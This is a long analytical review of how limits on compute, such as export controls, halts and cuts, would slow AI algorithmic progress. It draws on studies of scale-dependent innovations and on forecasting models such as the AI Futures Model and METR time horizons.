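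Improvements in algorithms could keep increasing the number of experiments a developer can run with the same compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a developer can train a model of last year's quality with a third of the compute, and so run three times as many experiments on such models. This helps only as long as the developer can still learn something useful about better models from those experiments. Chan and colleagues also suggest that researchers may learn to extrapolate more accurately from small experiments, or shift towards methods that rely less on compute. They consider the evidence mixed on whether limited compute would hold back progress.

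Outsiders cannot easily tell how much slack companies have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how developers divide compute between activities. But that division could also change because software became more efficient or investors applied pressure, and companies might classify similar work differently. Companies are also reluctant to share these figures, and in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute.

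### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers are the closest thing to a natural experiment on a compute shortage. OpenAI, for example, spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai, according to the figures given earlier.

If Z.ai had as many researchers as OpenAI, and the two inputs had equal weights and a σ of 1, its research effort would be 4.8 times lower than OpenAI's. If algorithms also improved 3-fold a year, the return to research were 1, and the companies exchanged no ideas, Z.ai's algorithms would be about 17 months behind OpenAI's. Its smaller training runs would put its models further behind. Yet Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, many of the best of which are Chinese, trail the best closed models by only four months.

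Greater substitutability could explain part of the difference. With a σ of 2.58, the same gap in compute would reduce research effort only 2.5-fold, which corresponds to a lag of about 10 months. But a short lag does not show that Chinese researchers produce as many ideas with fewer chips, because Chinese developers can also use foreign ideas. The technical reports of Moonshot and DeepSeek describe careful work with small models and efficient designs, but both companies also adopted Muon, which other researchers had invented and published. Distillation lets a developer benefit from a leader's training compute as well as its ideas.

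They also have more chips than would be expected from the rules alone. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the restrictions. Developers also held chips they had bought earlier, and rented advanced chips in other countries.

On 16 November 2026, the US government announced rules to close that last route by stopping overseas data centres from using advanced chips to serve companies headquartered in China. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

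This forecast is unusually useful because it comes from a developer and concerns a specific loss of compute. If the interval between releases is inversely proportional to research effort, it doubles when effort halves. With a constant exponent of 0.5 for compute, Moonshot would have to lose 75 per cent of its compute to halve its research effort, and with 0.67, about 64 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell which exponent fits better because they don't know what share of Moonshot's compute is overseas. Much of the delay could also come from slower final runs rather than slower research, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the restrictions.

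Other companies also expect delays. Tencent announced in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business over the coming year and a return to the previous pace in 2028. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. These forecasts came within weeks of the new rules, so they provide little evidence yet of how well researchers will adapt.

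Even a clear slowdown in 2027 would be hard to interpret. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies have clamped down on distillation while the government has restricted chips. If Chinese models then fall behind, much of the gap could be because their developers can no longer train on American models' outputs. Comparing developers that relied heavily on distillation with those that did not might help, but companies rarely admit to distilling.

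The shortage may also be temporary. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who think tighter restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give it more reason to develop its own. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on domestic chips is a major priority. He expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Moving to new chips takes engineers' time, so for a while the restrictions could leave less staff time for research as well as less compute.

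### Tests that could measure substitution

The cheapest test is the survey of research managers described earlier, which Cunningham and colleagues propose. Its questions about doubling staff, compute or both can show whether the inputs are substitutes, as well as giving λ and the weights. If the gain from doubling both equals the product of the two separate gains, σ is 1. If it is larger, the inputs are complements.

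In the earlier example, a manager expected progress to be 32 per cent faster with twice the compute and 52 per cent faster with twice the compute and twice the researchers. σ would be 1 if the manager expected doubling only the researchers to make progress 15 per cent faster. An answer of 10 per cent would suggest that the two inputs are complements, and 20 per cent that they are substitutes.

With equal weights and a λ of 1, doubling compute speeds up progress by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4 (a σ of about 0.71), 41 per cent if σ is 1 and 47 per cent if σ is 2.58. Few managers could judge such small differences reliably. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the pace by 2.4, 3.2 and 4.6 respectively, so the survey would be more informative if it asked about larger changes, although managers have less experience of those.

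A company could avoid relying on opinions by giving its research teams random amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this test ideal but expensive. The test would have to last long enough for teams to change how they work, since a test of a few weeks would make the inputs look less replaceable than they are. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries from each other, or those with little compute would benefit from the experiments of those with more.

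Besides the random compute budgets mentioned earlier, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing how well small experiments predict the results of large training runs. If the predictions are good, compute is less of a bottleneck. The paper acknowledges that testing this at the frontier would take a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

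Cunningham and colleagues suggest running experiments with AI labour, which is cheaper than human staff. An experimenter could give identical AI agents the same research problem many times, varying how much thinking they may do and how much chip time they may use. Epoch AI's test of AI researchers, for example, could be repeated with a tenth of the chip time and with ten times as much. But the models in that test wasted compute on repeated runs, so similar agents might misuse extra chip time where skilled people would not. The results would show how well compute can replace the work of those particular agents, and the experiment would have to be repeated for each new generation of models.

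## Efficiency gains that appear only in larger training runs

Some innovations save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. These *scale-dependent innovations* keep adding to measured algorithmic efficiency for years after their discovery, as long as training runs keep growing. If a developer's final training runs stopped growing, these additions would stop, and its measured progress could slow even if it kept all its researchers and experiment compute.

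### Two curves with different slopes

On logarithmic axes, a model design's loss falls along a nearly straight line as training compute rises. If a new design's line is lower than the old one and parallel to it, the design saves the same factor of compute at every size. If the line is also steeper, that factor grows as compute increases.

In the November 2026 revision of their study, Gundlach and colleagues fitted lines to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and to the LSTM, which it replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. With T as training compute in operations, the fits are:

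transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 / T^0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / T^0.067

The 1.9 is their value for the error that no model can remove. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer.

| Transformer's training compute | LSTM's training compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15 |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 37 |
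| 10^20 | 5 × 10^22 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^25 | 3,600 |

The gain is proportional to T^0.39, so it rises 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, even though the first and last rows use the same transformer design.

Suppose training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, its average since 2010, and new ideas raise efficiency 1.6-fold a year for runs of any fixed size. Larger runs raise the transformer's gain over the LSTM by another 1.76-fold a year, so progress measured against the LSTM is 2.8-fold a year. If runs stop growing, measured progress falls to 1.6-fold a year, less than half the previous rate on a logarithmic scale. This fall is immediate, whereas a halt in the growth of research effort slows progress gradually. A cap on the size of individual training runs would cause the same fall, even if it did not limit experiments.

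### Reconstructing a decade of progress

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 language-model study implies for 2012 to 2023. They first took a 3.6-million-parameter transformer and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most components made little difference. For example, a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a better way of encoding the order of tokens gave a 1.44-fold gain.

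The gains from the components also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the separate results predicted a gain of 3.55, but the actual gain was 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the actual gain was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved.

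Some innovations were hard to test at this size, so their estimates came from other work: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total explained gain to a factor of 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Efficiency gains that grow with scale could account for most of the unexplained improvement. The scaling exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early transformer with older components, and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Most of the increase therefore came from the switch to the transformer, while later refinements mostly reduced the compute needed by a similar factor at every scale.

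The second scale-dependent change corrected the balance between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and others found that this left the models with too little training text, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. For a training run of 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's formula gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

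The two rules diverge as compute grows. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the correction improved efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and it would improve it by a factor of about 46 at 10^25. The last figure measures an advantage over Kaplan's rule, which nobody uses any more to train models of that size.

For a frontier training run of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their reconstruction is:

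| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes in design | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 might come from data, many small innovations or errors in the fits. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study. Earlier versions gave larger totals. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave a 6,930-fold gain, and the November 2025 version gave more than 20,000-fold for the larger runs of 2025.

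These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, so training it took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. The reconstruction extends the fitted lines to a run about 65,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25 per cent in either direction, with the fit held in place at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

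The direction of the result is more certain than its size. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that Kaplan's team had already found a better exponent for transformers than for LSTMs in 2020, and attributes the difference to transformers' use of long contexts. The two scale-dependent changes also accounted for most of the logarithmic gain across the range of slopes that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

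### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same. The models' efficiency grows 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the assumed advantage over those is twofold at every scale.

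Both answers are correct, but they suit different purposes. The transformer is the natural reference for a forecast, because a developer facing a limit would keep using transformers. Measured against that reference, a developer whose runs stop growing loses the added training compute, but the past switch from LSTMs adds no further loss. It would be a mistake to assume that research alone could sustain a historical rate such as 2.8-fold a year, since part of that rate came from bigger runs.

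Gains that appear only in larger training runs may account for a large part of algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the study's earlier figures to compare progress at the frontier with progress in training runs fixed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the frontier and every 13 months at the fixed size. Most of the fixed-size gain came from the switch to transformers, and without it the doubling time would be far longer.

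The return to research is also lower when training runs cannot grow, as Chan and colleagues warned. In the example above, if research effort triples every year, the return is 0.94 when measured with growing runs and 0.43 when measured with runs of a fixed size.

### Other innovations that may depend on scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into two classes. A *compute-independent* innovation gives similar gains in small and large runs. A *compute-dependent* one helps little or even hurts in small runs, but gives large gains when compute increases. They classified seven innovations and estimated the gain from each using published results. They then tested five on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps.

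| Innovation | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
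| Rotary encoding of token order | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals at a steady size) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Josephson and colleagues conclude that the most valuable innovations tend to depend on compute, but that limits on hardware would not stop all progress. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative efficiency gain.

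The experiments provide little support for that share. They leave out the two innovations with the largest estimated gains, and the two compute-dependent ones they include never reached a gain of 1. The rise from 0.52 to 0.96 is what one would expect of a scale-dependent innovation, but it does not show that the gain would keep rising past 1. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent, because both innovations finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which should have given gains of at least 1 under the team's definition.

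Although layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention are classed as compute-independent innovations, together they gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, these innovations would give little benefit in frontier models.

Other studies have tested single innovations over a wider range of compute. The gain from mixture of experts probably depends on scale. Forethought cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and within each study the gain grows with compute. The constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues use may therefore be too low. For optimizers, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports nearly identical slopes in large runs, so a better optimizer reduces the compute needed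 by about the same factor at every size. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank slightly as Moonshot's runs grew.

Nobody has measured the equivalent curves for post-training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, rewards a model when it succeeds, so it cannot start working until the model sometimes does. Forethought thinks its gains therefore probably depend on scale. Benchmark studies don't show whether this is so either. Ho, Denain and colleagues discuss the possibility that better training recipes add more capability in larger runs, but leave testing it to future work.

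### A ceiling set by training compute

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what scale dependence could mean for a world in which training compute is fixed. The usual assumption is that an index of capability, C, equals effective compute:

C = A × T

Their alternative is:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. Beyond that point, the developer has methods that its training runs are too small to benefit from. The table shows what happens if T stays at 100 (in arbitrary units) while research continues.

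| Algorithmic efficiency, A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

Capability cannot exceed T squared, even if AI systems take over the research and make it far more productive. The unused methods would still help if T grew, though. If the developer in the last row could double T to 200, its capability would rise from 10,000 to 40,000.

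The ceiling may not take effect immediately. If A starts at a quarter of T and triples every year, a freeze on training compute does not affect the gains from research for about 15 months, after which they stop completely. If A already exceeds T and still triples every year, but T grows only 1.5-fold, capability grows 2.25-fold a year, compared with 4.5-fold under the usual formula.

Cunningham and colleagues do not claim that real algorithms behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues' results rule out the strict version, since some design changes helped at every size they tested. A more realistic model would let capability rise slowly past the point where A equals T, but nobody knows how slowly.

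Smaller runs could also make scale-dependent innovations harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an innovation may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tests it in a large run. Tom Davidson thinks researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but Josephson replies that "small" at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which few other researchers can use. A limit that applied only to final runs would still allow those experiments. Researchers can also detect a steeper scaling slope before the gain becomes large. The 2026 paper on scaling exponents reports two changes in model design that improve the slope, with a gain of up to 1.55x at 10^20 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of DeepSeek's final V4 run.

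### Whether research follows the available scale

Developers may have found so many scale-dependent innovations because compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company expecting its next run to be several times larger has a strong incentive to look for methods that suit larger runs, and little incentive to look for ones that would help only if compute were much scarcer. A lasting limit on compute would change those incentives, and researchers might find better ways to use runs of a fixed size, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this effect of incentives on the direction of innovation *directed technical change*.

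In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, participants compete to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' study, estimates that the records amount to an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2 in 2019. None of the winning methods clearly depends on large scale. The gains are slightly bigger in small models, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the methods are unlikely to work in larger ones.

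People who aim at a fixed size therefore find methods for that size, which is consistent with the reply. But 1.6-fold a year is well below most estimates for the frontier. A constrained company could make faster progress than the contest's participants, who have far fewer resources and must use fixed training data. However, the contest's rate may be inflated because early entrants could add improvements that others had made since 2019.

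Epoch AI's Anson Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already if they were. Academics have had good reason to search for years. But the leading companies, which employ many of the field's best-equipped researchers, have had much less reason to, so the past is an imperfect guide to what they would find if their compute were limited.

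Forethought adds that each increase in scale makes new methods worth exploring. If runs stopped growing at 10^27 operations, researchers would still have many ideas to try that were useless at 10^24, so progress might continue for some time before they ran out. It is even harder to predict from history how much they would find, because nobody has explored methods at that scale for long.

### Progress in 2025 without much larger runs

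The 2025 gains mentioned earlier came with little growth in training compute. If most progress needed ever larger training runs, it should have slowed when those runs stopped growing quickly. Ho thinks better data explains the gains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

Another explanation is that training compute did grow, but in a stage that outsiders rarely count. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. If that is typical, the events of 2025 are weak evidence of what would happen under a limit on all training compute. They do suggest that developers could still make considerable progress under a cap on pre-training alone.

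In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) directly measured how much data contributes to pre-training gains by testing combinations of model recipes and public datasets from different years on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold gain, while moving from the GPT-2 recipe to a 2025 recipe gave only 3.7-fold. Making both changes gave about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), which is less than the product of the two separate gains, so these gains overlap too.

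All of that progress came with the size of training runs held fixed, so a limit on their size would not have prevented it. But 10^19 operations is a millionth of the compute in DeepSeek's final V4 run, and Patel and Han warn that the balance could be different at the frontier. Model innovations may matter more there, partly because many of them are meant to keep very large runs stable. Careful filtering may matter less, because a large model can learn from mediocre text without losing much, and strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it many times. Also, most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, so progress from better data will run out unless developers can keep adding new or synthetic data.

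## Estimates of the slowdown under specific limits

A limit on chips slows AI progress by leaving a developer less compute for the experiments that improve its algorithms and less for training models with the algorithms it already has. Most published forecasts combine the two effects and report overall progress, meaning growth in effective compute (A × T) or in some capability that depends on it. A fourfold slowdown in such a forecast therefore does not mean that algorithms would improve a quarter as fast.

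### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months.

Their model assumes that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute. If 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by θ (theta) per cent, then:

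g_Y = θ × (g_T + g_A)

For g_A they use the long-run form of the growth equation, with experiment compute as the only research input:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the rate g_C, the two equations combine into:

g_Y = θ × (1 + λ/β) × g_C

Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute and the horizon of its models both grew at steady rates. In this model that can happen only if θ is constant. If θ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

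Whitfill and colleagues put θ at about 0.45 and take a return to research of 0.95 from earlier work, so the horizon's growth rate (g_Y) is about 0.89 times that of compute (g_C). A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year, which requires compute to grow 3.8-fold a year. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halved, compute would grow about 2-fold a year and the horizon would double every 14 months.

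About half of this slowdown comes from slower algorithmic progress. If the growth of final training runs halved while experiment compute grew as before, horizon growth would fall by only 26 per cent. The same framework implies that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about 3.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 37). It also implies that halving compute growth would eventually reduce this to 1.9-fold a year.

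Including research staff in the calculation hardly changes the result. When Whitfill and colleagues add staff as a second research input, growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Their formula gives staff a weight of 0.67, although the study they cite gave that weight to compute. Swapping the weights changes the estimated slowdown by only a few percentage points.

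They tested whether θ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so if θ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that compute could account for, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

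The line levelled off for the largest models. Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, so the largest had little data for its size, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95 per cent. A gently bending curve fits slightly better, at 97 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, and it covers only the first equation. Other models of progress could also have a constant θ, so the test provides no evidence that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, the assumption behind half of the slowdown.

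One forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, under which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. An agent that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay for one-month tasks would be seven years. For one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability, the delay would be two years, or seven if the bending curve is correct.

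Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes four years and so arrives three years late, while one that was two years away arrives six years late.

### The forecast and recent time horizons

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend in this forecast. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check.

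This makes the predicted delay look too long, but it does not contradict the predicted slowdown, which does not begin until about 2028. If a trend that doubles every 210 days reaches one-month tasks in 2029, one that doubles every 135 days reaches them around the start of 2028, before most of the slowdown in compute.

The speed-up is also a test of the formula. Under the formula, compute growth would have had to rise from about 4-fold to about 8-fold a year to shorten the doubling time from 210 to 135 days. The spending figures given earlier, combined with 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, imply compute growth of about 4.5-fold a year at OpenAI and 6-fold at Anthropic. Faster compute growth could explain part of the speed-up, but probably not all of it. AI research labour, which the main version of the model leaves out, could explain some of the rest. The main version also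 rules out a speed-up that sustains itself without more compute.

### A halt in compute growth

The AI Futures Model, which does include AI labour, works as a loop. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI systems can do. Human and AI coding labour together have an exponent of about 0.5, because of the parallelisation penalty. Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute in a CES function with a σ of about 0.87, which makes them mild complements, and multiplies the result by average research taste to get research effort. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency through the growth equation, and greater efficiency raises effective compute.

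The model's main outputs include the dates of the *Automated Coder* and superintelligence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI so valuable for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The next table uses an older set of Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters to show what happens when experiment and training compute both stop growing.

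| | No halt | Halt from the start of 2027 | Halt from the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder arrives | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from then to superintelligence | 1.3 years | Well over 5 years | 4 years |

With the earlier halt, overall progress that would have taken about three years takes about twelve, or four times as long. With the later halt, progress that would have taken 1.2 years takes 2.2.

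One of the model's authors explained the fourfold figure with simpler arithmetic. The exponent for experiment compute is 0.4, as before. A hundred times the labour is worth perhaps 3 times the research effort, which gives an exponent of 0.24. Experiment compute grows about 3-fold a year and staff about 2-fold, and in the model these rates slow to 2-fold and 1.5-fold by 2030.

Growth in compute therefore raises research effort by 32 to 55 per cent a year, and growth in labour raises it by 10 to 18 per cent. Using 40 and 15 per cent as middle values:

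ln 1.40 / (ln 1.40 + ln 1.15) = 0.336 / 0.476 = 0.71

About 70 per cent of the growth in research effort comes from compute. Using the original growth rates instead of middle values gives 73 or 74 per cent. If compute stopped growing, about 30 per cent of the growth in effort would remain, and algorithmic progress would eventually slow to 30 per cent of its usual pace.

Algorithmic progress would take years to slow that much. The next table applies the adjustment rule, assuming that research effort had been growing 1.6-fold a year (1.40 × 1.15) and algorithmic progress had been steady.

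| Time since the halt | Pace of algorithmic progress | Average pace since the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% of usual | 87% of usual |
| 2 years | 63% | 78% |
| 5 years | 46% | 63% |
| 12 years | 34% | 49% |

Algorithmic progress averages about half its usual pace over the twelve years. If algorithms and growth in training compute had each supplied half of overall progress, and training compute stops growing immediately, overall progress averages about a quarter of its usual pace.

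The size of the slowdown depends a good deal on the equal split. If training compute had been growing 4.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 10-fold, training compute supplied only 39 per cent of overall progress, and the same halving of algorithmic progress makes overall progress 3.3 times slower. If algorithmic efficiency had instead been growing 3-fold a year, overall progress is 4.7 times slower.

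The simple arithmetic matches the full model for the earlier halt. Progress that normally takes three years would take about twelve and a half. The arithmetic ignores AI labour, which would soften the slowdown, but it also ignores that a shortage of experiments limits the value of extra coding, and these two omissions seem to roughly cancel. For the later halt, the arithmetic gives 3.5 years and the model gives 2.2. The simulated AI systems do much more of the coding by 2029, which probably explains most of this gap. A halt after more years of growth also leaves a company with several times as many chips.

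*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the arrival of the Automated Coder until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, that compute doubles every six months, and that research compute has an exponent of 0.5. If compute stops growing at the start of the period, the period lasts 32 months, so progress is 1.8 times slower. The slowdown is larger in the AI Futures Model, where a halt in compute growth in 2029 made the somewhat longer path from the Automated Coder to superintelligence three times slower. Gan's model includes no separate benefit from larger training runs, so a halt slows progress less. Gan chose the numbers to study international agreements and does not present them as estimates.

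Under the same equations, a pause in research achieves less if chips keep accumulating. If a developer stopped all capability research for two years at the start of the period but kept installing chips, it would resume with 16 times as much compute and finish in 6.5 months instead of 18. The two-year pause would delay the end of the period by only about a year.

### The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates

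The default date of 2030 in the halt scenarios is outdated. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. The August update also changed the model so that a company has to spend compute on training before it benefits from better algorithms.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their forecasts much shorter in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (roughly 2^0.8). Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. Unless developers deliberately slow down, Lifland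 and colleagues now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

For the November update, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing ranges for every parameter in the model, including the one for how research effort responds to compute, and selected the simulated runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up. This selection may still change the forecast effect of a limit, because it favours combinations of parameters in which AI labour contributes more. The researchers also looked into why the model had been wrong, but could not reach strong conclusions.

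The new dates change the halt scenarios more than any new parameter would. On Kokotajlo's August forecast, a halt at the start of 2027 would come ten months before the Automated Coder, a shorter gap than in the scenario where the halt begins in 2029. The 2027 halt would probably delay that milestone by about one year instead of nine.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the reading of METR's estimate. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of Anthropic's acceleration, but it did not rule out a contribution from experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual amount of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, or about 30 per cent of a doubling on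 a logarithmic scale. If Tadepalli is right, a halt in compute growth would remove one of the causes of the recent acceleration, and the selected runs would understate the effect of the halt.

### A cut in compute

If a company lost four-fifths of its research compute but kept all its staff, its algorithmic progress would be 2.0 to 2.2 times slower, assuming a compute exponent of 0.43 to 0.5. The exponent range includes the 0.45 that Kwa takes from Greenblatt.

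The loss would be greater if AI systems did all the research, because the company would also have only a fifth as many AI researchers, though each would think as fast and as well as before. Multiplying the exponent of 0.5 for labour by the parallelisation penalty of 0.5 gives an exponent of 0.25 for the number of AI researchers. Adding the 0.5 for experiments gives 0.75, so progress would slow by a factor of 5^0.75, or about 3.3. One published estimate is 3.5, rounded up because experiments may matter more when labour is abundant and a shortage of chips might also slow each AI researcher down. The slowdown would be smaller if research depends heavily on data from outside the company.

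These figures cover only algorithmic progress, so a company that protected its final training runs would lose less overall. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers working 4 times as fast would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering 1.6 times as fast would make overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Both estimates, and Tadepalli's 1.24, are close to what Greenblatt's exponents give if algorithmic research accounts for two-thirds of overall progress. On that basis, a fivefold cut confined to experiments would at first slow overall progress by a factor of about 1.5.

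In a 2026 calculation based on the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in all of a company's R&D compute makes overall progress about 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The company cuts its compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training in equal proportion, and its compute then stays at the lower level. The comparison is with a company whose compute stays at the old level, so the slowdown would be larger relative to a company whose compute keeps growing.

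The usual formula for effective compute, A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, works badly for a sudden cut. If T is the company's current training compute and it falls tenfold, the formula implies that the company's best model immediately becomes ten times worse, although the company still has that model. This exaggerates the slowdown. If T is instead all the training the company has ever done, it barely changes after the cut, but each new algorithm then improves old training runs in the formula without anyone rerunning them, which understates the slowdown.

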